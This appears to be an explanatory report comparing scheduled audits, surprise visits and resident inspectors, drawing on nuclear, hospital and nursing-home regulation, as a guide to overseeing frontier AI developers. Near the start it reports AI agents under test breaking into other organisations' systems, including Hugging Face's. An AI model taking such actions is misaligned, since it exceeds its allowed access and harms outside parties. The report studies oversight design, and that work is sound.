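# Resident inspectors, unannounced inspections and embedded oversight of AI developers

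## Scheduled audits, surprise visits and resident inspectors: what each can detect

In many industries, outside inspectors check whether an organisation follows the rules that apply to it. They usually come on a date the organisation knows. Some arrive without notice, as the accreditors of American hospitals have done since 2006, and a few are based on site, as inspectors are at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. In 2026 the choice between these arrangements became an issue for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then promised to host outside evaluators with access much like an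 employee's.

Most of the evidence on whether such outsiders should work permanently inside frontier AI developers has to come from older inspection systems in reactors, hospitals, nursing homes, banks and slaughterhouses, because the AI industry has only a few weeks of experience. How far that evidence applies to AI developers depends on what each arrangement can detect. Working that out takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

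### Notice and time on site

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, treat how much warning an organisation gets and how much of the year the inspector spends there as separate choices. An assessment can last for a fixed period, until the work is done, or indefinitely. It can start when the developer invites it, at regular intervals, after an event such as a serious incident, or at a time only the evaluator knows.

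A scheduled audit is an examination against stated requirements on a date the inspected organisation knows in advance. An unannounced inspection is a visit made without telling the organisation the date. A resident inspector is a regulator's employee who is based at the inspected site. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer, whether for three weeks or for years, with access comparable to an employee's. A finding is a recorded failure to meet a requirement, which hospital and nursing-home inspectors call a deficiency. Escalation means passing a finding to someone who can compel a remedy. A resident inspector's own employer can usually compel one, but the embedded evaluators of 2026 came from private organisations with no legal power over the developer, so their findings had to go to someone else who could.

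Resident and surprise inspections can overlap. Staff expect a resident inspector to be on site, but they need not know in advance which room she will enter or which record she will ask to see.

The timing of an unannounced inspection can be easy to guess. American nursing homes are the best-documented case. State inspectors must visit each home without notice at least once every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that 74% of these inspections fall between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Just after an inspection the chance of another is close to zero, and it starts to climb steeply at around week 35. They also found that the time since the last visit is a good predictor of when the next one is near for New York restaurants, mines, public housing and the makers of drugs, food and tobacco products.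 A rule that requires inspections at regular intervals more or less guarantees this. Predictability, meaning how well an organisation can guess when the next visit will come, is therefore distinct from notice.

Working on site does not guarantee access either. After AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, staff of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days on site at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors work within agreed "strategic points" in facilities that the state has declared, and the state may send someone to accompany them. A developer's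 staff can also censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations to a channel the evaluator cannot read.

### Detection, deterrence and ordinary operation

Inspections serve three purposes. The first is detection, which means finding a fault or breach that exists at the time of inspection. The second is deterrence, a change in conduct caused by the prospect or presence of inspection, which can happen even when no inspector is present. The third is knowledge of ordinary operation, including how the place runs on a routine day, who actually makes the decisions, and which alarms the staff have learned to ignore. A regulator needs that knowledge to decide where to look next and to understand an accident.

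Gandhi and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions for nursing homes. Inspectors identify violations and require the home to correct them, the threat of a visit gives the home a reason to comply between visits, and the published results give families and the regulator some information about quality. This information is narrower than a feel for daily operation, but it goes out of date in the same way.

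Inspection systems are hard to judge because the better they deter violations, the fewer there are to detect. If deterrence worked perfectly, inspectors would find nothing, and their record would look the same as that of inspectors who missed every violation. A rise in findings after a reform might mean that inspectors improved or that the industry was being run worse. Gandhi and colleagues point out that researchers can usually observe compliance only during an inspection. To separate deterrence from detection, researchers need a measure that does not depend on inspectors' reports, such as payroll records, injuries or deaths.

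Advance notice also lets a site have the right engineer and documents ready. An AI developer may need time to vet the visitor, issue a company laptop and arrange supervision. Charnock and colleagues list the lack of such preparation as a drawback of surprise visits, and add that surprise may gain little where the thing being examined is hard to manipulate beforehand.

### An illustration: a ten-day breach and a permanent fault

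The numbers in this example are invented. One breach occurs at a site during a 365-day year. It lasts 10 days, all within that year, and leaves no trace afterwards. Staff can hide it completely if they know a visitor is coming. Each visit lasts one day. Each unannounced visit falls on a day chosen uniformly at random, independently of the other visits and of the breach. An unannounced visitor who arrives during the breach always detects it. A resident inspector is on site every day and has an independent 5% chance of noticing the breach on each of its 10 days.

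The announced audit finds nothing. One random visit a year catches the breach with probability 10/365, about 2.7%. Four visits catch it with probability 1 − (1 − 10/365)^4, about 10.5%. The resident catches it with probability 1 − 0.95^10, about 40%.

The comparison changes if the breach is instead a permanent fault that nobody can hide, such as a missing fire door. Assume that the fault is equally likely to arise on any day, that every visitor sees it, and that the resident still has a 5% chance of finding it each day. Advance notice then makes no difference to detection, because the door is missing whether or not the staff expect a visit. Notice might even help, if it prompts someone to install the door. The arrangements differ only in how long the fault goes undetected.

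| Arrangement | Chance of catching the 10-day breach | Average wait before someone finds the permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| One announced audit a year, same date each year | 0% | 183 days |
| One unannounced visit, on a random day in each year | 2.7% | 213 days |
| Four unannounced visits, on random days in each year | 10.5% | 75 days |
| Resident with a 5% daily chance | 40% | 20 days |

The resident comes out well ahead because she has ten chances to notice the breach. The other assumptions favor the visitor, who never misses anything, while the resident overlooks the breach 19 days out of 20. A regulator that could send equally infallible visitors on 19 random days a year would match her, with a 41% chance of catching the breach, and would use 19 inspector-days instead of 365. If a visitor had only the resident's 5% chance of noticing, one visit a year would catch the breach about once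 in 700 years.

The 40% figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. Residents take weekends off, and if the breach spans only seven working days, the chance drops to 30%. A much bigger assumption is that each day gives her an independent chance of detection. If whatever hides the breach on the first day keeps hiding it (a falsified log, a room she has no reason to enter), ten days of presence are no better than one, and her chance is 5%. The chance at a real site probably lies somewhere between. Because the staff always know she is in the building, the 5% daily chance must already account for their attempts to hide things from her. If the daily chance is 1.1%, she does no better than four surprise visits, and at 0.3% no better than one.

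Assuming that breaches happen on random dates also overstates an inspector's chance of catching one. If inspectors followed the nursing-home schedule and a site could choose when to commit its breach, the site would face almost no risk of detection in the weeks after an inspection, even without a tip-off.

The same figures give a crude measure of deterrence. A firm that cares only about expected money will refrain from the breach if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. The penalty has to be more than 36 times the gain with one random visit a year, about 9.5 times with four visits, and 2.5 times with the resident. A big enough fine can replace many visits. Where the law caps fines, or nobody has the power to impose one, deterrence depends more on the frequency and timing of visits.

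### When random timing works better, and when fixed dates do

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used police and speeding drivers as a metaphor for school examinations. In an illustrative case, police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains 1 from speeding on each mile. If the police keep their positions secret, the driver runs a 10% risk of a fine on every mile. With a fine of 20, the expected loss is 2 per mile, so the driver obeys along the whole road, whereas announcing the positions would secure obedience on only 10 miles. With a fine of 5, the expected loss is 0.5 per mile, so secrecy deters no speeding, and the police do better to announce their positions and secure obedience on those 10 miles.

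Secrecy deters breaches only if the expected penalty still outweighs the gain from a breach when monitoring is spread thin. Otherwise, concentrated monitoring works better. Lazear therefore concluded that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires. In the theory of policing developed by Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), the best strategy can include random crackdowns, which are spells of intense surveillance with gaps between them. Traffic data from the Belgian police supported some of the theory's implications.

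Regulators more often care about something that builds up and decays, such as the condition of a kitchen or the quality of a school, than about what someone is doing at a given moment, as police do when they watch a driver. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models quality that changes over time. A firm's quality switches between high and low at rates that depend on its hidden effort, and the firm earns money in proportion to its reputation, meaning the public's estimate of its quality. The regulator pays a fixed cost for each inspection, learns the true quality and publishes it. There are no fines. The regulator commits in advance to a rule for timing inspections, which must make full effort worthwhile for the firm at every moment.

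Effort today benefits the firm only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection. The firm therefore discounts a future inspection at the interest rate r plus the rate λ at which quality changes. It keeps up full effort as long as the expected value of e^(−(r+λ)T), where T is the time until the next inspection, stays at or above a threshold q = k(r+λ)/λ, where k is the cost of effort. A higher cost of effort therefore requires earlier inspections.

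With fixed dates, this incentive is weakest on the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest off. The regulator has to make the gap short enough to keep the firm working even on that day, so the incentive is stronger than necessary for the rest of the cycle. Random inspections, with the same chance every week regardless of how long ago the last one was, keep the incentive at exactly the necessary level all the time. With the values Varas and colleagues use in one of their numerical examples (r = 0.1, λ = 1, k = 0.2, with time in years), q is 0.22. The longest fixed gap that sustains full effort is then about 1.4 years. Random inspections sustain it with an average of one every 3.2 years, less than half as many visits.

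That result holds when the regulator wants only to motivate the firm. If the firm needs no motivating and the regulator wants information it can act on, for instance to catch a hazard before it causes a disaster, fixed dates are best. Random visits may come a week apart, when there is almost nothing new to learn, or years apart. The missing fire door would go undetected for six months on average with an inspection on a fixed date each year, but for twelve months with visits that arrive at a constant random rate averaging one a year.

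Varas and colleagues find that when both aims matter, the best policy can be a mixture of scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm is left alone for a fixed period. The regulator then inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list, from which it picks at random regardless of how long each has waited. The policy tends towards random visits when effort costs firms more, because they are more tempted to slack. It also tends that way when quality is very short-lived, because a firm can then improve just before a known inspection date.

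In the model by Varas and colleagues, as long as information has some value to the regulator, cheap inspections lead to fixed dates and expensive ones to random timing. By their summary, Lazear found the reverse, with predictable monitoring when it is very costly and random monitoring otherwise. The results differ because Lazear's police may have too few patrols to deter everyone and must choose where to give up on deterrence, while the regulator in the Varas model always seeks full effort from the firm. If inspections are cheap, that regulator already inspects so often for information that the firm has enough reason to work, so it can choose the most informative dates. If they are expensive, visits are rare and the firm has barely enough reason to work, so the regulator randomizes the timing to get the most deterrence from each visit. High inspection costs alone therefore don't favor either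 surprise or scheduled visits. The choice also depends on whether inspectors have enough resources to deter the conduct at all.

The model's result also depends on other assumptions. Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would shift the best policy towards fixed reviews, because the fines would provide some of the motivation. The model also assumes that the regulator keeps its promises. A regulator that oversees many firms can make a random policy credible by inspecting a set share of them in each period, but this would be harder with only a handful of frontier AI developers. As real-world support, they cite a field experiment in which workplaces inspected at random by OSHA, the American safety regulator, had a 9.4% fall in injury rates compared with uninspected ones. This is good evidence that inspections have an effect, but the experiment did not compare surprise inspections with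 announced ones, and repairs made after the visits could account for part of the fall.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an agent who loses his job if an inspection shows that he has shirked. Predictable inspections are best if his work mainly produces breakthroughs, as at a start-up, while random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. An agent who neglects maintenance brings the breakdown closer and may not be around for a punishment far in the future, so it helps to put some of the risk of inspection right at the start. Neglecting innovation prolongs the project, so a fixed date works better in that case. A frontier AI developer does both kinds of work, but the safeguards an outside inspector would look at (monitoring, access controls, containment of agents under test) are mostly there to prevent breakdowns.

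In this model, an inspection uncovers past as well as present shirking, because shirking leaves lasting evidence. If every lapse leaves evidence and the work affects neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns, random and fixed inspection dates work equally well. If only some lapses leave evidence, a second inspection soon after the first is mostly wasted, which is a reason to space visits out even when random timing would otherwise be best. The ten-day breach escaped the announced audit because it left no trace. If it had left a log entry that staff could not alter, an auditor who read the log would have found it at any later audit, announced or not. For an AI developer, the case for surprise inspections therefore depends largely on which breaches leave records that nobody inside can edit.

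Self-reporting is another reason to inspect on fixed dates. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a regulator that wants a firm both to comply and to report its own breaches. In the model, compliance is highest when the regulator inspects at regular intervals and suspends inspections while the firm is reporting a breach. The result depends on the firm knowing whether it is complying and having good reason to tell the truth about it, including a heavy penalty if an inspection shows that it lied.

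A resident inspector fits this theory poorly. Varas and colleagues, like Ball and Knoepfle, treat an inspection as an event with a cost and a result. A resident draws a salary whether or not anything happens, notices things imperfectly, and presumably gets better at it as she learns the site. Charnock and colleagues argue that continuous presence closes the gaps between reviews and lets an evaluator follow a repair through to the end. They concede that it ties up scarce staff and that long proximity can weaken an evaluator's independence. These arguments are sensible, but they rest on reasoning and analogy with other industries, and the timing models can't be used to estimate the size of the gains or losses. That requires evidence from sites where inspectors have been resident for years.

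## Resident inspectors at American nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, has stationed its own inspectors at reactors since 1978. Good records show what these inspectors do, how they spend their time and how quickly they leave, but the evidence that they make reactors safer is much weaker.

### The regional system and its replacement

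Before 1978, inspectors worked from five regional offices and travelled to the plants. An operating reactor typically received about two inspections a month, each lasting two to five days, according to *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980). Regional inspectors spent only about 25% of their working time inspecting on site, or ten hours of a 40-hour week. They spent about two of those hours watching people work and the rest reading the operator's documents.

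The NRC's inspectors checked the operator's own quality controls because the agency held that inspection could not make a plant safe, and that safety comes from conservative design, good people and good management. Volgenau (1977), who ran the NRC's inspection office, acknowledged in *NRC Inspection Alternatives* that the agency therefore had to place considerable confidence in the operator's records.

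The regional visits also offered little surprise. NRC policy favored unannounced inspections where possible, though supervisors could give notice so that the right people and records were available. Most NRC inspection officials thought notice made little difference, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Managers could generally predict when an inspection would come, and an inspector could take 30 minutes to get through the gate.

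From June 1974 to late 1976, the agency tried posting two inspectors near four reactor sites. Its evaluation found that the inspectors spent more time on site and knew the plants better. It found no clear evidence that they had lost their objectivity, but a trial with only two inspectors was unlikely to produce much evidence either way.

Volgenau's staff then compared five options, with projected costs for 1981. The cost column covers the whole inspection office, and the last column divides the cost added to the regional system by the on-site hours added.

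| Option | Staff | Annual cost | Hours on site | Added cost per added hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectors only | 925 | $43.1 million | 175,000 | – |
| Inspectors near clusters of sites | 1,098 | $51.3 million | 220,000 | $182 |
| Full-time inspectors at every site | 1,147 | $55.4 million | 375,000 | $62 |
| The same, with round-the-clock presence at operating reactors | 1,410 | $66.9 million | 825,000 | $37 |
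| Full-time inspectors, plus one always in each operating control room | 1,784 | $80.5 million | 1,320,000 | $33 |

The staff recommended the third option, even though round-the-clock presence appeared to cost little per hour. Maintenance and testing happen mostly on the day shift, so the staff doubted that they could give a highly qualified inspector meaningful work at night. They also judged that full-time posting carried the greatest risk to objectivity. GAO later described the study's criteria as very subjective.

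### Three Mile Island and the expansion

The Commission approved the program in June 1977, two months after President Carter asked for resident inspectors. The NRC wanted 22 residents in place by the end of September 1978 but had only eight. By the end of December it had 18, of whom 11 were at sites with operating reactors, five at construction sites and two at fuel facilities.

Three months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The plant had no resident inspector, so NRC inspectors had to travel there from the regional office near Philadelphia. The accident therefore wasn't a failure of resident inspection, but it also doesn't show that a resident would have prevented the meltdown. GAO cautioned that one might not have.

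The accident did get the program more money and a much faster timetable. In July 1979 the Commission decided to put at least two residents at most sites. The NRC had 57 residents in November 1979 and planned for 157 by the end of the 1980 fiscal year, seven of them at Three Mile Island. The following March, the NRC (1980) reported in a letter to the Senate that 53 reactor sites had residents.

Budget limits then forced the NRC to back away from having two residents per site. Callan writes in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (1997) that the 1981 policy guaranteed one resident at each site, with more depending on the plant's design and record. By December 1982 the NRC had residents at 82 sites. An NRC backgrounder from December 2022 puts the total at about 150 residents, with at least two at each plant.

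The rapid rollout weakened the regional offices, which supplied most of the first residents and lost many of their most experienced generalists. GAO found that, because each region had a quota to fill, the agency had sent some inspectors to the sites where they were most willing to live instead of starting with the plants that had the worst records. This was bad for safety and made the program harder to evaluate. If inspectors chose their sites, a later comparison between plants with and without residents might reflect those choices as much as the inspectors' work.

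### What a resident does

Residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch the operators carry out procedures. They walk through the plant and look at the condition of equipment. When a crew tests or repairs an important system, a resident may watch the work and check that the crew follows the written procedure, uses calibrated instruments and returns valves and switches to their proper positions. Residents do some of this work at night or on weekends. Regional specialists visit to inspect areas such as welding, radiation protection and security.

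Much of a resident inspector's job is reading the plant's own problem reports. Operators run a corrective action program, in which employees report faults and managers decide how serious they are and who will repair them. The inspector checks whether the operator has understood the problem and whether the repair worked. Employees can also bring safety concerns directly to the inspector.

When something goes wrong, the resident gives the NRC its first independent account. Greher and colleagues describe a case in which a reactor shut down automatically late at night and the operator called the resident at home. He went back to the plant, assessed the situation and told headquarters there was no serious problem. Without him, the agency would have had to rely on the operator's account until someone arrived from the regional office.

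Between October 1978 and June 1979, the first resident inspectors spent about 95% of their working time on site but only 53% of it inspecting, which was still roughly double the regional inspectors' share. They spent another 16% writing up inspections and 19% on support work, including requests from other NRC offices. Some residents spent about 15% of their time collecting mail. The NRC feared that a utility might tamper with mail delivered to the plant, so it sent residents' mail to a post office that could be 25 miles away.

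A real resident inspector spends half of her working week on other tasks and is less likely to notice a breach during that time, unlike the resident in the earlier illustration.

Since 2000, the NRC has graded findings by risk under its Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors first decide whether a failure is "more than minor". The operator must still correct a minor failure, but the NRC generally doesn't document it as a finding. Anything more serious goes through a risk assessment and receives a color: Green for very low safety significance, then White, Yellow and Red as significance increases. Findings above Green get more review within the agency and can lead to extra inspections.

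### Access, secrecy and the power to stop a reactor

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, gives resident inspectors their right of entry. FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, requires the operator to open its records, premises and activities to inspection. The operator must also give inspectors a rent-free office for their exclusive use, where nobody can see or overhear them. Residents get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and complied with the rules on security, radiation and personal safety.

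The word "equivalent" also limits inspectors' access. NRC guidance on the phrase discusses plants that require new employees to take training or have an escort while they learn the site, and it uses regular employees' access as the benchmark for inspectors. When a commenter objected that the rule allowed warrantless searches, the NRC answered that every license holder had consented to lawful inspections in advance. It added that federal employees must keep proprietary information confidential and that the agency reviews inspection reports for such information before releasing them.

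The regulation also requires the operator to ensure that its employees and contractors don't announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the site, unless the inspector asks them to. This preserves some surprise, but in a blog post that Kearney (2017) reposted, the NRC said it had cited plants over the years because workers had tipped off their colleagues. GAO thought in 1979 that resident inspectors made surprise visits by regional inspectors less important, except for security checks.

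A resident has access to the reactor but doesn't control it. In 1979 GAO asked NRC officials what a resident should do if he saw a safety valve open that should be closed. Some said he should only observe, while others thought he should at least speak up. Nobody GAO contacted thought he should ever take over the controls, because the plant staff were far better trained. The simulator course for residents lasted seven days, compared with two or three months for a licensed operator.

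The Commission can order a plant to shut down, and it delegates that power to senior officials. A resident who wants a shutdown has to persuade them. The plant's license can force one more quickly. Its technical specifications require the operator to shut the reactor down if certain safety equipment stays out of service for too long, so a resident who shows that a pump doesn't work can cause a shutdown without an order. Otherwise, findings go to the regional office, which processes them and can escalate the serious ones.

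### What GAO found in 1979 and 1985

In its 1979 review, GAO favored combining resident inspectors with regional ones, but acknowledged relying on subjective data. The NRC had no definite way to measure whether inspection worked. The review's firmest figures were on inspectors' time and training, and even the estimate that residents spent 20 to 25% of their time on clerical work came from their own questionnaire answers.

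One NRC official suggested using the number of violations residents reported. Over 12 months, one resident had reported 14 and another two. Several officials said the totals were lower than they had expected. One speculated that residents were losing their objectivity, and another that they were passing their violations to regional inspectors to record. Greher and colleagues added that residents might be getting plants to comply. The director of the inspection office said he didn't know what a low number would mean, and GAO agreed.

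A special NRC team was supposed to evaluate both the plants and the inspection program, and to check that inspectors remained objective. GAO found that in about two years the team had evaluated the management of five sites. None of them had a resident inspector, so the NRC largely missed an early chance to compare inspection with and without residents.

The evidence on deterrence was also opinion. Most NRC staff thought that residents made operators more careful, and plant personnel seemed to agree, saying it was human nature to take more care when someone is watching. The utilities liked having residents, who resolved small questions quickly and communicated well with headquarters, but would not say that residents improved safety. Neither opinion is strong evidence, because the utilities had some reason to play down the regulator's contribution and the NRC had some reason to play it up.

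GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985) reported that total inspection hours at plants had almost doubled, but the requirements that inspectors had to check had also grown, and the average inspection time per plant fell in 1983. These figures measure effort, while the favorable results came from a survey. Many inspectors and utility officials said that inspection had improved since Three Mile Island, and most believed that it ensured safe operation. However, about 40% of the inspectors said they didn't have enough time to ensure that plants complied with regulations.

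GAO recommended that the NRC analyze which inspections it was carrying out at each plant and how often they detected violations. The agency began compiling quarterly data in October 1985, but GAO noted when it closed the recommendation that the data did not include the frequency of violations. Seven years into the program, the NRC still had no good measure of what its inspectors achieved, although it could tell Congress how many hours they worked.

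### How long a resident may stay

Residents live near the plant and see the same people every day, which raises the risk of regulatory capture, where inspectors come to serve the interests of those they inspect. Resident bank examiners and meat inspectors face the same problem. The NRC bars residents from sharing car pools with plant staff, discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, and limits how long they can stay at one plant.

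That limit began at three years, and the NRC raised it to five in 1981. The agency dropped the fixed term in January 1984, then returned to five years as the desired maximum in 1988. It began moving to a seven-year pilot in the 1998 fiscal year, partly to save $1.75 million in relocation costs. Its 2022 backgrounder gives the limit as seven years.

The 1984 change followed GAO's November 1983 report, *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors*. GAO objected that forced moves would reduce the agency's competence. American plants did not follow a standard design, and residents generally said they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. Some said that after a couple of years, isolated faults they had noted early on had begun to form patterns that pointed to deeper problems. On those estimates, learning the plant takes up 33 to 67%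 of a full posting under a three-year limit, 20 to 40% under a five-year limit and 14 to 29% under a seven-year limit.

The NRC also expected resident inspectors to lose an average of $7,700 when they relocated, and GAO feared that many would resign rather than move. When the agency began reassigning regional inspectors to reactor sites, the annual loss rate among reactor operations inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had received notice of a move or expected one.

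GAO found little evidence that residents were losing their objectivity, which the limit was meant to prevent. The NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem, although GAO conceded that its tests for objectivity were limited. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without requiring them to move, and its regulator had identified no cases of lost objectivity. GAO proposed encouraging residents to move rather than requiring it, and relying on other checks, such as a new supervisor every three years, monthly visits from supervisors and two-week assignments at other plants. These precautions are sensible, but if a regulator has trouble detecting capture, finding few cases is weak evidence that capture is rare.

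Turnover seems to have been a bigger problem than the limit, judging by Callan's figures from 1997. In November 1997, the average resident had been at the current site for 1.36 years and the average senior resident for 2.13 years. If everyone had served a full five years, with arrivals spread evenly, the average would have been 2.5 years. By GAO's standard, many of the junior residents were still learning their plants. The program lost 11% of its residents in the 1994 fiscal year and 22% in 1997, when 22 moved to other NRC jobs and 17 left the agency. New recruits often went to a site within six months of joining and had to finish qualifying there.

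Callan wrote that the five-year rule appeared to have helped keep residents objective, but gave no measurement of this. The staffing records clearly show that the rule reduced residents' experience. Better pay and promotion prospects might have improved residents' knowledge of their plants more than a longer limit would have.

### Davis-Besse

The most serious known failure of the resident system came to light in March 2002 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel found a cavity about six inches deep. In the worst spot, only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the high-pressure water in the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten away the steel over several years, while resident inspectors were working at the plant.

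The cavity was hard to see because the lid sits under insulation inside the containment building, and people can examine it properly only when the reactor is shut down for refueling. But there were other signs. Boric acid fouled the coolers that circulate air inside the containment, so staff had to clean them repeatedly. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged with rust-colored particles and needed changing far more often than usual. During the 1998 and 2000 refueling shutdowns, workers found boric acid deposits on the lid and did not remove them all.

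The NRC's Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force, which reported in September 2002, found that NRC inspectors knew about several of these symptoms but had not traced them to their source. It concluded that the damage had been preventable, and that the NRC, the operator and the industry had not adequately followed up on earlier experience with leaking nozzles and boric acid. It also found that the operator had not given safety problems enough attention, and that the NRC had not brought together what it knew about the plant when assessing the plant's performance.

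Daily presence added little here. Insulation hid the lid whenever the reactor was running, and people who had grown used to the clogged filters were unlikely to see them differently the next day. A specialist who knew how boric acid attacks steel and asked to see the bare lid during one refueling shutdown would probably have done more than another year of daily rounds.

Davis-Besse also complicates the case for long postings. Residents had told GAO that they began to notice patterns after a couple of years, and Davis-Besse had such a pattern. But familiarity can make an odd symptom seem normal, and a newcomer might have asked why the plant needed to change its filters so often. One plant can't show which effect is stronger, but the case suggests that residents need visiting specialists and someone outside the plant to put their observations together.

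The power to shut the plant down did not solve the problem either. In autumn 2001, after inspections at other plants found cracked nozzles, NRC staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The operator objected, and the agency agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February. Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity then. Headquarters could act without a finding from the residents, but without one it had a much weaker case for overruling the operator.

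### Fewer inspection hours from 2025

In 2025 and 2026 the NRC made the largest cut to reactor inspection since it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up nuclear power, required the agency to identify improvements to its inspections. An executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 inspectors started checking the minimum number of items under each procedure. They had previously aimed for a number between the minimum and the maximum.

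King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, proposed further cuts in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Together with the 2025 changes and a separate security plan, these would reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. The program required 2,012 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site, so the reduction would leave about 1,250. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), annual security inspection hours would fall from 287 to between 149 and 170.

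King's plan kept at least two residents at every operating power reactor but changed their work. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC eliminated five of the residents' inspection procedures and kept eight. The eliminated procedures, which covered subjects such as flood protection and plant modifications, had uncovered few problems, and the agency moved their most important parts into other procedures. Residents will use some of the time saved to help with engineering, security and emergency inspections that regional specialists used to handle.

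The Commission approved the plan on 25 March 2026, with changes recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). The staff had wanted to drop the regular team inspection of each plant's corrective action program, but the Commission kept it, with a narrower scope, every three years. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, gives the team size as two instead of four. The Commission also scheduled the main engineering inspection every three years, instead of annually as the staff had proposed.

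King defends the cuts by arguing that plants have improved much faster than inspection has shrunk. Between 2000 and 2024, the annual number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that significantly raise the risk of an accident) fell by about 60%. Since 2020, automatic and emergency reactor shutdowns have been at roughly half their early level, despite a slight rise towards 2024. The average number of findings above Green per year has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in the preceding period. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7% before the reform.

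Shutdowns and precursors are better evidence than findings, because they depend much less on what inspectors choose to write down. They are reasonable evidence that American reactors are safer than they were in 2000. But the plants might not stay that safe with fewer inspections, since inspection may be one of the causes of the improvement. King credits plant modifications and better maintenance, among other things, and concedes that the staff can't calculate exactly how many hours of inspection are needed.

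A low count of findings is a weaker reason to drop a procedure. Matthew Marzano, one of the five commissioners, approved most of the plan but objected to parts of it. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, argues that engineering inspections look for equipment that is close to failing, so they mostly produce findings of very low significance, and their value becomes apparent only in an emergency. A low count may also mean that a procedure is deterring failures.

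King's data on Green findings show how unreliable such counts are. In 2013, the NRC's regions differed widely in how many they documented. The agency trained inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently in 2015, and the number of findings fell. Findings that inspectors identified fell far more steeply than those revealed by something going wrong at the plant. Findings reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. These data are some of the best evidence that inspection affects detection, but they cover the whole program and can't show how much residents contributed.

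Marzano also worried about the residents, who will take on areas that specialists used to cover. He asked for training and enough regional staff to support them. The Commission ordered training as needed and told the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work, as "the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing". *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up* (Camacho, 2026) places the cuts within the same shift. Davis-Besse gives some support to Marzano's concern, because the residents there had no one to connect a set of familiar symptoms to a known kind of corrosion.

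The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* makes the opposite case. It describes the residents' inspections as more targeted, keeps residents as the agency's eyes and ears, and promises less duplication for the plants. Much of this is plausible. A resident who no longer has to complete overlapping checklists has more time to investigate anything unusual, which is what residents were asking for in 1979. But the reform also gives residents new duties that take up some of that time, and it is not clear how much will be left.

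The NRC has also adjusted the threshold for a "more than minor" failure and expects to document fewer findings of very low significance, so a fall in findings will be weak evidence of safer plants. Shutdowns and precursors will be more informative, but the cavity at Davis-Besse grew for years without causing a shutdown. Operators must still correct failures that no longer count as findings, and Marzano asked that public inspection reports include enough information for later inspectors to check that they did. The Commission has ordered an assessment of the changes' combined effects and said that the staff can change the program again if safety declines significantly. Marzano feared that the NRC would then be reacting to problems that inspectors used to catch early.

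## Unannounced hospital surveys and whether surprise finds more

The evidence on surprise inspections at hospitals is better than the evidence on resident inspectors at reactors. The date when American hospital accreditors stopped announcing their visits is known, and researchers in Denmark randomly chose which hospitals would get a surprise visit. Regulators of nursing homes, chemical plants and drug factories have also compared announced visits with unannounced ones. Most of these comparisons found no difference. The largest reported gain from surprise comes from drug factories in India, where the regulator had no control group.

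### Why accreditation matters to hospitals

The Joint Commission is a private nonprofit that accredits American hospitals and other health care providers. Its doctors, nurses and administrators visit each one at least every 36 months to check it against the commission's standards, according to its *Joint Commission FAQs*. Accreditors call these visits surveys.

Accreditation is voluntary, but hospitals have a strong financial reason to seek it. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety requirements, the Conditions of Participation. A hospital can show that it meets them by passing a state agency's inspection or by holding accreditation from a body that Medicare has approved. Medicare "deems" a hospital with such accreditation to comply. The Joint Commission's *On-site Survey Process Fact Sheet* notes that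 many of the Commission's standards for these hospitals correspond to Medicare's conditions.

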